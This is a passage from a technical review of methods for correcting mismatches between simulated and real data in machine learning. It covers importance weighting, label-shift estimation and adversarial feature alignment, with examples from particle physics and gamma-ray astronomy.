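With equal numbers of real and simulated events, 90% of the bright images in our example are real, which again gives a weight of 9. The probabilities have to be accurate, especially near 1. If the classifier outputs 95% instead of 90%, the weight more than doubles, to 19.

### When the weights fail

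Importance weighting works only if the simulator produces every kind of event that occurs in the real data. If it never produces bright images, there are none to upweight, and the weighted sample contains only faint ones. Simulations on a fixed grid of telescope directions have this problem at every direction between the grid points. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (Hemo, Sefi and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case from robotics. If an action always leads to one state in the simulator and a different one in reality, the importance ratio is either zero or infinite.

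Irrelevant details can destroy the overlap too. Simulated and real telescope images differ most in pixels that hold mostly noise, so a good network might recognise nearly every simulated image from its noise alone. It would then give almost every simulated event a weight near zero, even if the noise had no bearing on the type of particle. Computing the weights from a few chosen features avoids this, but corrects only those features. Another option is to learn features on which simulated and real events overlap. In a toy model of robot training, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (Lei, Liu et al., 2026) found that such alignment explained about half of the variation in the loss, while the ratio of simulated to real data explained only a fifth.

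Even with full overlap, a few very large weights can give the result so much variance that it is useless. Weights multiply across independent features. With two features that each differ as much as brightness does in our two-bin example, 1,000 simulated events carry about as much information as 15 real ones, and with three features, about 2. Capping the weights reduces the variance but introduces bias. In the example with brightness alone, a cap of 5 raises the effective sample size only from 123 to 143, and bright images then make up 83% of the weighted sample instead of 90%. Hemo and colleagues avoid most of this variance by using the simulator only to make an estimate from real measurements more precise. That isn't possible here, because the loss on a real event can't be measured without its true label.

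Reweighting fails most seriously when the simulation has the wrong posterior. Suppose the bright images are like the earlier case in which hadrons were twice as common as predicted, so the posterior for a gamma ray is 1/2 in the simulation and 1/3 in reality. The 100 bright simulated events have a total weight of 900, which is split into 450 for gamma rays and 450 for hadrons when it should be 300 and 600. Even perfect weights on the features cannot fix this, because a gamma ray and a hadron with the same features get the same weight. Comparing features cannot reveal the error either, because the weighted simulation has exactly the right share of bright images.

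Such failures seem common. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) cites recent empirical work in which the covariate-shift assumption often failed in real-world datasets.

 

### Why large networks ignore the weights

Under covariate shift, the best classifier is the same with and without weights, because simulated and real data have the same posterior. The weights matter when a model is too simple to reproduce the posterior everywhere. Such a model must make errors somewhere, and the weights determine where errors increase the loss most. A large network can fit every training example, so it doesn't have to trade accuracy in one region for accuracy in another.

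In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained such networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear effect. Networks trained with different class weights then agreed with each other about as often as networks trained with the same class weights but different random starting points. The effect of weighting also faded in a language model that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning, but this took over 100 epochs, and people usually train such models for three or four.

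The shape of the loss explains the fading. For large margins $z$, cross-entropy behaves like $e^{-z}$, and a weight $w$ turns this into

$$w\,e^{-z}=e^{-(z-\ln w)}.$$

The weight therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by $\ln w$, which is only 5.5 for a weight of 256. Once a network has separated its training data, it can keep lowering the loss by increasing all the margins, so a fixed reduction of 5.5 matters less and less. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proved that for linear classifiers on separable data, training converges to the boundary with the largest margin, whatever the weights.

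This account also fits what Byrd and Lipton found about regularisation. An L2 penalty, which discourages large network weights and so limits the margins, restored some of the effect of reweighting. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not limit the margins and restored none. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, also helped, for reasons that remain unclear. But with an L2 penalty, the strength of the correction depends on the strength of the penalty, and there is no obvious way to choose the right one.

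Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, instead changed the loss to one that falls like $1/z^{\alpha}$ for large margins $z$. A weight $w$ then has the same effect as dividing the margin by $w^{1/\alpha}$, and this effect does not fade as the margins grow. They trained on ten times as many cats as dogs and tested on equal numbers of each. The table gives test accuracy for $\alpha=1$. The "stronger weights" are the usual ones raised to the power 3/2, because their theory for linear classifiers suggested that exaggerated weights would work better.

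| Loss | No weights | Usual weights | Stronger weights | Usual weights, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 60.5% | 57.8% | 57.4% | 62.5% |
| Polynomial tail | 56.4% | 60.4% | 63.0% | 63.4% |

Unlike cross-entropy, the polynomial loss responds to the weights. But stopping early brings cross-entropy to within a percentage point of the best result, so much of the benefit is available without a new loss. With more tuning, the polynomial loss reached 67.3%, while a competing method that adjusts the network's outputs for each class reached 69.3%.

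These experiments all weighted whole classes or groups. There is less evidence on covariate shift. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) found no gain from weighting when the mix of animals and vehicles within each class changed, but every model in that test was right only about 50% of the time, so we can learn little from the result.

A simpler remedy is to change the sample itself. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples of one class affected the trained network, even though weighting the loss did not. In the two-bin example, keeping all 100 bright events and only 11 of the faint ones gives the right proportions with 111 events, slightly fewer than the effective sample size of 123 under weighting. If a simulator is available, generating more bright events is often better.

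### Estimating the real class proportions

Weights based on features do not correct for label shift. In the earlier example of a balanced simulation and a sky with 1% gamma rays, they would leave a posterior of 0.9 unchanged when the right value is 0.08. Under label shift, $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same and cancels from the weight, which becomes $p_t(y)/p_s(y)$, one number per class. The network does not need to be retrained with these weights. Multiplying its predicted probabilities by them and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the posterior for the real data, provided that the original probabilities were accurate.

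The real class proportions are unknown, but the classifier's predictions on unlabelled real data can reveal them. Suppose that a classifier flags 80% of simulated positives and 10% of simulated negatives. If a share $\pi$ of the real events are positive, it should flag a share $0.8\pi+0.1(1-\pi)$ of them. If it actually flags 31%, then

$$\pi=\frac{0.31-0.1}{0.8-0.1}=0.30.$$

With more than two classes, the simulated rates form a confusion matrix $C$, whose entry $C_{ji}$ is the probability that the classifier predicts class $j$ for an example of class $i$. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) describes the general method of solving $\mu=Cq$ for the real class proportions $q$, where $\mu$ lists the share of real events predicted to be in each class. The matrix must be invertible, which for two classes means that the classifier flags positives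 and negatives at different rates.

The other standard method uses expectation-maximisation, the same kind of alternating procedure as Dawid-Skene. It starts from the simulated proportions and repeats two steps:

1. Adjust each real event's predicted probabilities to the current estimate of the proportions: $q_k(i)\propto \dfrac{\pi_i}{p_s(i)}\,\hat p_s(i\mid x_k)$, rescaled to sum to one over the classes $i$.
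2. Set each $\pi_i$ to the average of $q_k(i)$ over all real events.

In our example, with a balanced simulation, flagged events would have an 89% probability of being positive and the others 18%. The estimated share of positives starts at 50%, falls to 40%, 35%, 33% and 31% over the next four rounds, and converges to 30%. The two methods agree here because the classifier has only two possible outputs. With finer scores, expectation-maximisation can use information that is lost in the confusion matrix.

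However, expectation-maximisation assumes that the predicted probabilities are accurate. If the classifier were overconfident and gave flagged events a 99% probability instead of 89%, the estimate would settle at 39%. The confusion-matrix method would still give 30%, because it uses measured rates. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) reports that expectation-maximisation has been the more accurate method in earlier comparisons, but only after the probabilities were calibrated in a separate step.

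### A wrong false-positive rate

Both methods fail if the simulated rates are wrong, as in the earlier example of a cut on telescope images. Suppose that the classifier flags 20% of real negatives instead of 10%. The same 31% of flagged events then implies

$$\pi=\frac{0.31-0.2}{0.8-0.2}\approx 0.18.$$

The 30% estimate is therefore 12 percentage points too high. With 10,000 real events, its standard error would be only 0.7 points, so it would look precise.

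Changing the threshold can sometimes reveal the problem, because each threshold gives its own estimate of $\pi$, and under label shift the estimates should all agree. But this check fails if the false-positive rate is 20% because one in seven real negatives looks exactly like a positive, while the rest look like simulated negatives. Every threshold then gives an estimate of 30%, and so would any other method that compares the features of real events with those of simulated positives and negatives. Hadrons that transfer most of their energy to a neutral pion could cause roughly this error.

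### Estimators that tolerate some violations

*Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) points out that most estimators of class proportions have been tested only under label shift. Recent work relaxes the assumptions of label shift.

Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, allows a share $\lambda_0$ of the real events to come from any distribution at all. Expectation-maximisation is a way of computing the maximum-likelihood estimate, and Lecestre proved that, if the source model is exact, this estimate $\hat\beta$ satisfies

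$$C\,\lVert\hat\beta-\beta\rVert_1^2\le\lambda_0+\frac{k\ln(n/k)+\xi}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-e^{-\xi}$. Here $\beta$ lists the class proportions among the uncontaminated events, $k$ is the number of classes, $n$ is the number of real events, and the constant $C$ depends on how distinct the classes are. The proportions are not identifiable at all if the feature distribution of one class is a mixture of the others.

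The bound guarantees a small error only when contamination is rare. For two classes and 10,000 events, the sampling term is about 0.2%, and contamination has to be small compared with that to be negligible. In the example above, negatives that look like positives make up 12% of all events, so even with $C=1$ the bound allows each class's share to be off by 17 percentage points.

*Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses several labelled sources and assumes that most of them satisfy label shift. For each source, the method measures how well a mixture of its classes can reproduce the features of the target data. It then drops the outliers and estimates the target's class proportions from the remaining sources. The user must supply an upper limit on the share of sources that violate label shift. A physicist could use simulations based on different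 hadronic models as the sources, but the method would not catch an error that most of the models share.

Zhang and colleagues relax the calibration requirement instead. Their method counts the classes of the most confident predictions, then goes through the remaining events from most to least confident, adjusting each prediction using the class proportions counted so far. It uses only the most probable class of each event, so the exact probabilities matter less. The method beat expectation-maximisation on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, it still assumes that each class looks the same in the source and target data, so it would not correct the estimate of 30%.

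*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) lets class proportions change differently in different groups. For example, a disease might become more common among the old and less common among the young while its overall share stays the same. Ordinary label-shift methods would not detect this change. The paper's method models the proportions as a function of chosen features, such as age, and fits that function by expectation-maximisation. It had higher balanced accuracy than existing methods in tests that included hospital records, especially when the overall proportions had not changed. It still requires the remaining features to keep the same distribution within each class and group.

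### Correcting simulated particle jets

The strongest way to correct a wrong $P(x\mid y)$ is to use real data whose class is known by some other means. Particle physicists often have such data. At the Large Hadron Collider, a quark produces a jet, a narrow spray of particles. A heavy particle that decays into several quarks can produce one wide jet with several "prongs", and classifiers use the jet's internal structure to recognise it. Simulators get this structure partly wrong. According to *The Lund Jet Plane* (2018), their predictions of how often a jet's particles split at a given angle and momentum differ from one another by up to 30%.

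The CMS Collaboration (2025), in *A method for correcting the substructure of multiprong jets*, reweights simulated jets to correct this:

1. Find real jets from W bosons, which decay into two quarks. In events with a pair of top quarks, a muon, missing momentum and a separate jet mark one top quark's decay, and the wide jet on the other side is likely to contain a W boson if it has the right mass. Simulations supply an estimate of the remaining background, which the physicists subtract.
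2. Divide each jet into one subjet per quark and trace how each subjet splits further. Record the angle and relative momentum of every splitting on a grid called the Lund jet plane.
3. In each cell of the grid, divide the frequency of splittings in real data by the frequency in the simulation.
4. Multiply the ratios for all the splittings in a simulated jet to get its weight, then rescale the weights so that they average one.

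These weights compare real and simulated jets of the same class, so they can correct the feature distribution of that class. Poor overlap and large weights are problems here too, so CMS restricts each ratio to between 0.2 and 5. Where a cell has no real or no simulated splittings, it uses a ratio of 1 with an uncertainty of 100%.

To test the method where the right answer was known, CMS used one simulator, Herwig, in place of real data and corrected another, Pythia, to match it. The table shows the share of jets that passed a selection.

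| Jet | Pythia | Corrected Pythia | Herwig |
|---|---|---|---|
| W boson, 2 prongs | 0.43 | 0.33 (+0.04, −0.06) | 0.36 |
| Top quark, 3 prongs | 0.49 | 0.39 (+0.08, −0.10) | 0.42 |
| Hypothetical particle, 4 prongs | 0.53 | 0.52 (±0.03) | 0.53 |
| Hypothetical particle, 6 prongs | 0.41 | 0.42 (±0.02) | 0.41 |

The correction removed more than half of the error for W bosons and top quarks, though it overshot slightly. The simulators already agreed on jets with four and six prongs, so the test shows only that the correction did little harm there. The correction also brought the simulation closer to real jets on several measured features at once, including neural network scores. The corrected pass rates for W bosons and top quarks agreed with direct measurements.

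No known particles produce enough jets with four or more prongs to check the method directly, and these are the jets for which physicists most need it. Using the method on them assumes that a quark radiates in much the same way whatever the jet around it. The correction factor is therefore less certain for these jets, with an uncertainty of 13 to 18 percentage points for six-prong jets compared with 5 to 7 points for W bosons.

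Weights that correct one feature of the simulated data can leave another wrong. *Modern jet flavour tagging in hadronic Z decays with archived ALEPH data* (2026) describes a similar correction for data from an older CERN experiment. It uses one jet in each event to identify the type of quark, then reweights the simulation according to the classifier's score for the other jet. The simulated scores then agree well with the real ones, but the combined mass of the two jets is still biased, apparently because the simulator gives the jets the wrong energies.

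## Aligning the features of simulated and real data

Importance weights become useless when a network can tell simulated events from real ones by irrelevant details such as pixel noise. Another approach is to train the network to compute features that have the same distribution in simulated and real data, and to classify events from those features. Ideally, the features leave out the noise, which the simulator reproduces poorly, and keep the shape of the image, which it reproduces well. Training uses labelled simulated events and unlabelled real ones, a setting known as unsupervised domain adaptation.

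### Domain-adversarial training

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the best-known method, and Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, extended and tested it. The network has three parts. A feature extractor turns each event into a list of numbers. From these numbers, a label head predicts the event's class and a domain head predicts whether the event is simulated or real. Each training step works as follows:

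1. Compute the features of a batch of events, half of them simulated and half real.
2. Compare the label head's predictions for the simulated events with their labels, which gives the class loss $L_y$.
3. Compare the domain head's predictions for all the events with their actual origin, which gives the domain loss $L_d$.
4. Update each head to reduce its own loss.
5. Update the feature extractor to reduce $L_y$ and increase $L_d$.

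If $\theta_f$ stands for the weights of the feature extractor and $\mu$ for the learning rate, the last step is

$$\theta_f\leftarrow\theta_f-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_f}-\lambda\,\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta_f}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the alignment. The minus sign in front of $\lambda$ is the only departure from ordinary training. A gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain head takes care of it. The layer passes the features on unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on its way back, so standard software can train all three parts at once.

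Suppose the domain head gives a real event an 80% probability of being real, a loss of $-\ln 0.8=0.22$. Ordinary training would change the features to raise that probability, but the reversed gradient changes them to lower it. If the features carry no information about the event's origin, the domain head can do no better than 50%, a loss of $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. Because the domain head's gradients are noisy early in training, Ganin and colleagues start with $\lambda=0$ and raise it towards 1, reaching 0.46 after a tenth of the training.

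They tested the method on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and MNIST-M, which consists of MNIST digits blended with patches of colour photographs. They withheld the true labels of these images during training.

| Labelled source | Unlabelled target | Source only | Domain-adversarial | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated numbers | SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
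| Computer-generated traffic signs | Photographed signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |
| MNIST | MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| SVHN | MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |

The method did not help in the opposite direction, from MNIST to SVHN, where accuracy stayed at about 25%. Ganin and colleagues note that a network trained only on the plain MNIST digits computes very different features for the two datasets, which probably makes them harder to align.

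### Minimising the maximum mean discrepancy

A variant replaces the domain head with a formula for the distance between two sets of features. The maximum mean discrepancy is the largest difference between the average of a function over the simulated features and its average over the real ones, for any function in a chosen set. For a rich enough set, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, as *Deep Transfer Learning with Joint Adaptation Networks* (2016) explains. Its square depends only on the similarity $k(z,z')$ of pairs of events, called the kernel:

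$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb E\,k(s,s')+\mathbb E\,k(t,t')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(s,t),$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the features of two simulated events and $t$ and $t'$ those of two real ones.

Suppose a single feature equals 0 for every simulated event and 1 for every real one, and let $k(z,z')=e^{-(z-z')^2/2}$. Two events of the same origin have a similarity of 1, and a simulated and a real event have a similarity of 0.607. The squared discrepancy is therefore $1+1-2\times0.607=0.79$. If training moves the feature to 0.5 for the real events, the squared discrepancy falls to 0.24. *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (2015) uses a version of this measure that combines several kernels. Training minimises the class loss plus $\lambda$ times the discrepancy, with no opposing updates to balance.

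### The Ben-David bound

The usual justification for both methods is a bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of classifiers under consideration. With unlimited data, every classifier $h$ in $\mathcal H$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d(S,T)+\varepsilon^*,$$

where $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is its error rate on the target, here the real data. With finite samples, the bound has a further term that shrinks as the samples grow. The three terms on the right are:

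- **Source error, $\varepsilon_S(h)$.** This is the classifier's error rate on simulated events, which have labels.
- **Distance, $d(S,T)$.** Any two classifiers in $\mathcal H$ disagree on some share of the simulated events and some share of the real ones. The distance is twice the largest difference between these shares for any pair. Measuring it takes no labels.
- **Joint error, $\varepsilon^*$.** This is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in $\mathcal H$ can achieve. Measuring it takes true labels for real events.

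The proof compares $h$ with the classifier $h^*$ that achieves the joint error. On real data, the error rate of $h$ is at most the error rate of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two classifiers disagree. This disagreement rate is at most $\tfrac12 d$ higher on real data than on simulated data, where it is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

Ganin and colleagues estimate a similar distance by training a separate classifier to tell the two kinds of data apart. If its error rate is $e$, the estimate is $2(1-2e)$, which is 0 for a classifier that can only guess and 2 for a perfect one. Training can thus reduce the source error and the distance, but it uses no information about the joint error, which researchers usually assume is small. Most of the bounds listed in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) also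 contain a term that nobody can estimate from the available data.

### Perfect alignment with every label wrong

The joint error depends on the features, so alignment can increase it. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one feature. Simulated events are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −1/2 are positive. Real events are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 are positive. A classifier that labels everything between −1/2 and 3/2 as positive classifies every event in both sets correctly.

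If the feature extractor now adds 1 to the simulated values and subtracts 1 from the real ones, both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are perfectly aligned. But the simulated positives are now above 1/2 and the real positives below it. For example, a simulated event at −0.2 and a real event at 1.8 both move to 0.8, although the first is positive and the second negative. Any prediction a classifier makes at a given point is wrong for one of the two sets, so its error rates on the two sets always add up to 100%, and a classifier that makes no errors on the simulation is wrong about every real event.

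If $\mathcal H$ contains the classifiers that call one interval positive, the terms of the bound are:

| | Original feature | Aligned feature |
|---|---|---|
| Source error of the trained classifier | 0 | 0 |
| Half the distance | 1 | 0 |
| Joint error | 0 | 1 |
| Bound on the target error | 1 | 1 |

Alignment has moved the whole problem from a term we can measure to one we cannot. It has also made the result worse, since any interval that fits the simulation perfectly on the original feature misclassifies at most half of the real events.

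A good alignment also exists. If the extractor replaced each real value $x$ with $2-x$, the real positives would lie above 1/2, like the simulated ones, and the classifier would always be right. Both alignments give zero source error and zero distance, so no calculation without real labels can distinguish them.

### When the class proportions differ

Both classes are equally common in that example. If their proportions differ between simulation and reality, perfect alignment always causes errors. Suppose half of the simulated events are positive but only 10% of the real ones are. A classifier with zero source error labels half of the simulated events positive. With perfect alignment, the real events have the same distribution of features, so it labels half of them positive too. Out of 1,000 real events, it labels 500 positive when only 100 are, so at least 400 of those labels are wrong and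 the target error is at least 40%.

By the same argument, if the features are perfectly aligned, any classifier's error rates on simulated and real data add up to at least the difference between the two proportions of positives. If gamma rays make up half of the simulated events and 1% of the real ones, that difference is 49%. If label shift were the only mismatch, a classifier that made no errors on the simulation without alignment would make none on real data either, so the alignment would cause all of this error.

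Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound that also covers imperfect alignment:

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\ge\tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\big)^2.$$

Here $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. $Y_S$ and $Y_T$ are the true classes in the source and the target, and $Z_S$ and $Z_T$ are the features. The bound applies when the classes differ at least as much as the features do. With perfect alignment and proportions of 50% and 10%, it shows only that the total error is at least about 7%, so the direct argument is much stronger. Neither result explains the one-dimensional example, where the proportions match and both lower bounds are zero. Matching proportions are necessary but not sufficient for perfect alignment to work.

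Zhao and colleagues also trained domain-adversarial networks on three sets of digits whose class proportions differ. In all four pairings, accuracy on the target rose within 10 iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source kept improving. The decline fits the theory, though other effects of long training could contribute. Someone without target labels could measure only the improving source accuracy and would not know when to stop training.

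### Success, failure and an undetermined case

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, show that the target error depends on the real labels even when the features are aligned. When the source error and the feature mismatch are both zero, their bounds imply that the target error equals the labelling disagreement, which is the average difference, over real events, between the posteriors of simulated and real events with the same features.

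They illustrate this with clusters of points in a plane. The feature extractor can only project the points onto a line, and it uses the direction that minimises source error plus feature mismatch.

- **Success.** In both sets, the upper clusters are positive and the lower ones negative. Training picks the vertical direction, and the target error is 0%.
- **Failure.** The points are the same, but the real labels are upside down. Training never uses those labels, so it picks the same direction, and the target error is 100%.
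- **Undetermined.** The source error is lowest for the vertical direction, but the feature mismatch is lowest for either of two diagonals. Two compromises, one leaning left and one leaning right, have exactly the same total loss. One gives a low target error and the other a high one, and nothing in the training data favours either.

Mehra and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this ambiguity. They added misleading examples, equal to 10% of the source data, to standard image benchmarks. This caused several alignment methods to match the wrong classes with each other, and in some cases accuracy on the target fell to almost 0%.

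### Extra blur and a wrong prior

Whether alignment helps in practice depends on what the simulator gets wrong. Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025), in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, tested this systematically, although their networks infer a simulator's parameters instead of classifying events. In their larger experiment, the parameters are the 256 pixels of a small image of a digit, and the simulator is a camera that blurs it. A network trains on 50,000 MNIST digits to recover the original image from the blurred one. It then faces one of four changes:

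- **Wrong prior.** The digits come from USPS, another set of handwritten digits, which has narrower margins. The camera is unchanged.
- **More blur.** The camera blurs the image more than the simulator assumes.
- **Noisy pixels.** A tenth of the pixels turn black or white.
- **Black rows.** Two of the 16 rows turn black.

The prior is the distribution that the simulator draws its parameters from. A wrong prior is equivalent to label shift, because the quantity of interest has a different distribution while the camera still works as assumed. The other three changes alter what the camera records for a given image. The table shows the normalised error of the recovered images, averaged over three runs.

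| Method | Wrong prior | More blur | Noisy pixels | Black rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 0.252 | 0.169 | 0.326 | 0.326 |
| Adversarial, $\lambda=0.01$ | 0.342 | 0.109 | 0.231 | 0.174 |
| Adversarial, $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.344 | 0.110 | 0.207 | 0.173 |
| Adversarial, $\lambda=1$ | 0.373 | 0.135 | 0.252 | 0.223 |
| Mean discrepancy, $\lambda=0.01$ | 0.312 | 0.134 | 0.266 | 0.264 |
| Mean discrepancy, $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.322 | 0.323 | 0.253 | 0.175 |
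| Mean discrepancy, $\lambda=1$ | 0.393 | 0.325 | 0.324 | 0.324 |

Adversarial alignment reduced the error for every change to the camera but raised it when the prior was wrong. Elsemüller and colleagues explain that alignment discards whatever in the real data conflicts with the simulator, which helps when the conflict comes from blur or dead pixels. But if the real digits differ from the simulated ones, alignment also discards the evidence that could have corrected the prior.

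Aligning the features more closely did not always reduce the error. With a wrong prior and $\lambda=0.1$, adversarial training reduced the measured distance between simulated and real features from 0.249 to 0.016, but the error rose by more than a third. In the last row of the table, the distance is zero because the features have lost all information about the image, and the error is nearly the same for all three changes to the camera.

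Some failures also did not show up in tests on simulated data. In a simpler experiment, networks estimated the average position of 100 points in a plane. When the real points were much more scattered than the simulated ones, networks trained adversarially failed badly on the real points but still did well on the simulated ones.

Elsemüller and colleagues suggest checking on real data whether alignment has brought the features closer together, and whether the inferred parameters, when put back into the simulator, reproduce the real observations better than before. The second check correctly indicated a problem when the prior was wrong, as the mismatch with the observations grew from 0.081 to about 0.15. It was much less useful in the simpler experiment, where it did not respond to errors in the assumed scatter. It is also harder to apply to a classifier, because a class label alone doesn't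 contain enough information to reproduce an event.

### Matching the proportions before aligning

If differing class proportions cause the damage, one remedy is to reweight the simulated events before they reach the domain head. *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics* (Kharuk, 2026) tests this on a simulated array of nine particle detectors. The network estimates the energy of each cosmic-ray shower, so the distribution of energies, called the spectrum, takes the place of the class proportions. The "real" data came from a second simulation, so the true energies were known. The table shows the distance between the estimated and true spectra, with energies scaled from 0 to 1. The lowest achievable distance is about 0.003.

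| What differs in the "real" data | No alignment | Adversarial alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the detector pulses | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| How fast the signal falls with distance | 0.143 | 0.014 |
| Energy spectrum only | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Signal fall-off and energy spectrum | 0.143 | 0.14 at best |

Alignment worked well as long as the simulated and real spectra matched. When only the spectra differed, a shower of a given energy looked the same in both sets, so there was nothing to correct, and alignment shifted the estimates towards the simulated spectrum. The labelled simulated events limited this shift, because the network could not change its estimates for real showers without also changing those for similar simulated ones. When the fall-off differed too, it could, and the labels no longer limited the shift.

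Kharuk's remedy sorts the estimated energies into bins after each pass through the data. In the domain loss, each simulated event then gets the weight

$$w_b=\frac{\text{share of real events in bin } b}{\text{share of simulated events in bin } b}.$$

The domain head can then no longer use the spectrum to tell the two sets apart. When the mean energies of the two spectra differed by 0.3, the weights reduced the error from between 0.09 and 0.29 to between 0.03 and 0.09, depending on the fall-off. When the spectra matched, the weights raised the error from between 0.008 and 0.030 to about 0.05. The method is also circular, because the weights depend on the same energy estimates that it is supposed to correct. In some tests, overestimated energies led to weights that reinforced the overestimate, although the error stayed bounded.

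The domain loss did not show whether alignment had worked. It settled at $\ln 2$, the value for indistinguishable data, in both successful and failed runs. In a successful run with the wrong fall-off, a new classifier trained on the finished features still told simulated from real events 94% of the time, up from 83% without alignment. The network had to measure the fall-off to correct for it, and the fall-off identifies the real events. So the estimates can be right even when the features are not aligned.

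Kharuk also proposes testing whether to align the features by training an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs events, on simulated events only. Its reconstruction error was about 20 times higher on "real" events when the pulses or the fall-off differed, but no higher when only the spectrum differed. This test would not detect the earlier case in which one in seven real negatives looks exactly like a positive, because every real event then resembles some simulated one.

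### Higgs bosons produced with top quarks

*Adversarial domain adaptation to reduce sample bias* (Clavijo, Glaysher and colleagues, 2020) is an early demonstration in particle physics. The task was to pick out collisions that produce a Higgs boson together with two top quarks. The main background is top quarks produced with bottom quarks, and simulators give different predictions for it. These differences were the largest source of uncertainty in the analysis that prompted the work.

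They trained on one simulation of the background and treated a second as unlabelled real data. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a random Higgs event scores higher than a random background event.

| Training | First simulation | Second simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Without alignment | 0.776 | 0.657 |
| With alignment | 0.760 | 0.760 |

They also set a cut that keeps half of the Higgs events and calculated the share of selected events that are Higgs events. Without alignment, this share was 14.8% in the first simulation, and the share in the second differed by 47% of that value. With alignment, the share in the first was 13.7%, and the second differed by 0.3% of that value.

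Because the second simulation had labels, Clavijo and colleagues could verify that alignment improved the classification and did not just make the scores more alike. They could not verify this for real collisions, which may differ from both simulations. The 0.3% measures only how well the two simulations agree. The test was also easier than a real analysis in some ways, because both sets used the same simulation of Higgs events and the search for a network architecture used the second simulation's labels.

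The share of Higgs events mattered here too. Higgs events made up 5% of both sets in the domain loss. When the true share in the second set differed from this by a factor of two, the AUC shifted by 1.4%. Clavijo and colleagues tried to correct this with pseudo-labels, but these were so unreliable that the gap between the simulations was as large as it had been without alignment. They concluded that using real collisions would require a good estimate of the share of Higgs events, which is close to what the experiment is meant to measure.

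One workaround is to align on a different process whose real events physicists can identify. In *Sim-to-Real Domain Adaptation For High Energy Physics*, Baalouch, Poli and colleagues (2019) did this in a search for a forbidden decay of the tau lepton, using another particle's well-known decay, which has a similar pattern. Alignment reduced the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of simulated and real events from 0.19 to 0.06, while accuracy on simulated data fell from 88.1% to 84.0%. They concluded that the classifier performs equally well on real data. Matching scores don't establish this, since in Zhao and colleagues' one-dimensional example the scores match perfectly but every real prediction is wrong.

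### Gamma-ray limits from Carpet-3

Alignment was central to a measurement on real data in *Isotropic diffuse gamma-ray flux limits from Carpet-3 experiment data using neural networks* (Dzhappuev, Dzaparova et al., 2026), which searched for very energetic gamma rays arriving evenly from all directions. Carpet-3 is an array in the Caucasus that records the particles of a cascade when they reach the ground. Cascades from gamma rays contain fewer muons than those from hadrons. The physicists had to rely on simulation because they could not estimate the background from source-free sky, as telescopes do, when the gamma rays they were looking for would come from every part of the sky.

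Their network combines the signals of 400 detectors with muon counts and other measurements into 32 features, which feed a label head and a domain head. The label head trains on simulated gamma rays and protons. The domain head compares real events with simulated protons only. Nearly all real events should be hadrons, so this keeps the class proportions in the two sets almost equal. The physicists also had to select simulated protons whose cascade sizes matched those of the real events, because otherwise the domain head could separate the two sets by energy alone.

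Alignment reduced the divergence between the score distributions of real events and simulated protons by a factor of about 15. The physicists then counted how many protons in an independent simulated sample passed as gamma rays, and scaled this number up to the 161,076 real events. This assumes that real hadrons pass as often as simulated protons do. Similar score distributions are weak evidence for that, because around 1.3 PeV (a PeV is $10^{15}$ electronvolts) only about 4 in 100,000 simulated protons pass the cut, and the divergence mostly reflects the other 99,996.

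The table compares the expected background with the number of gamma-ray candidates.

| Energy at the centre of the bin | Expected background | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 PeV | 15 | 11 |
| 0.24 PeV | 8 | 55 |
| 0.42 PeV | 5 | 27 |
| 0.75 PeV | 3 | 18 |
| 1.3 PeV | 1.6 | 2 |
| 2.4 PeV | 0.9 | 0 |

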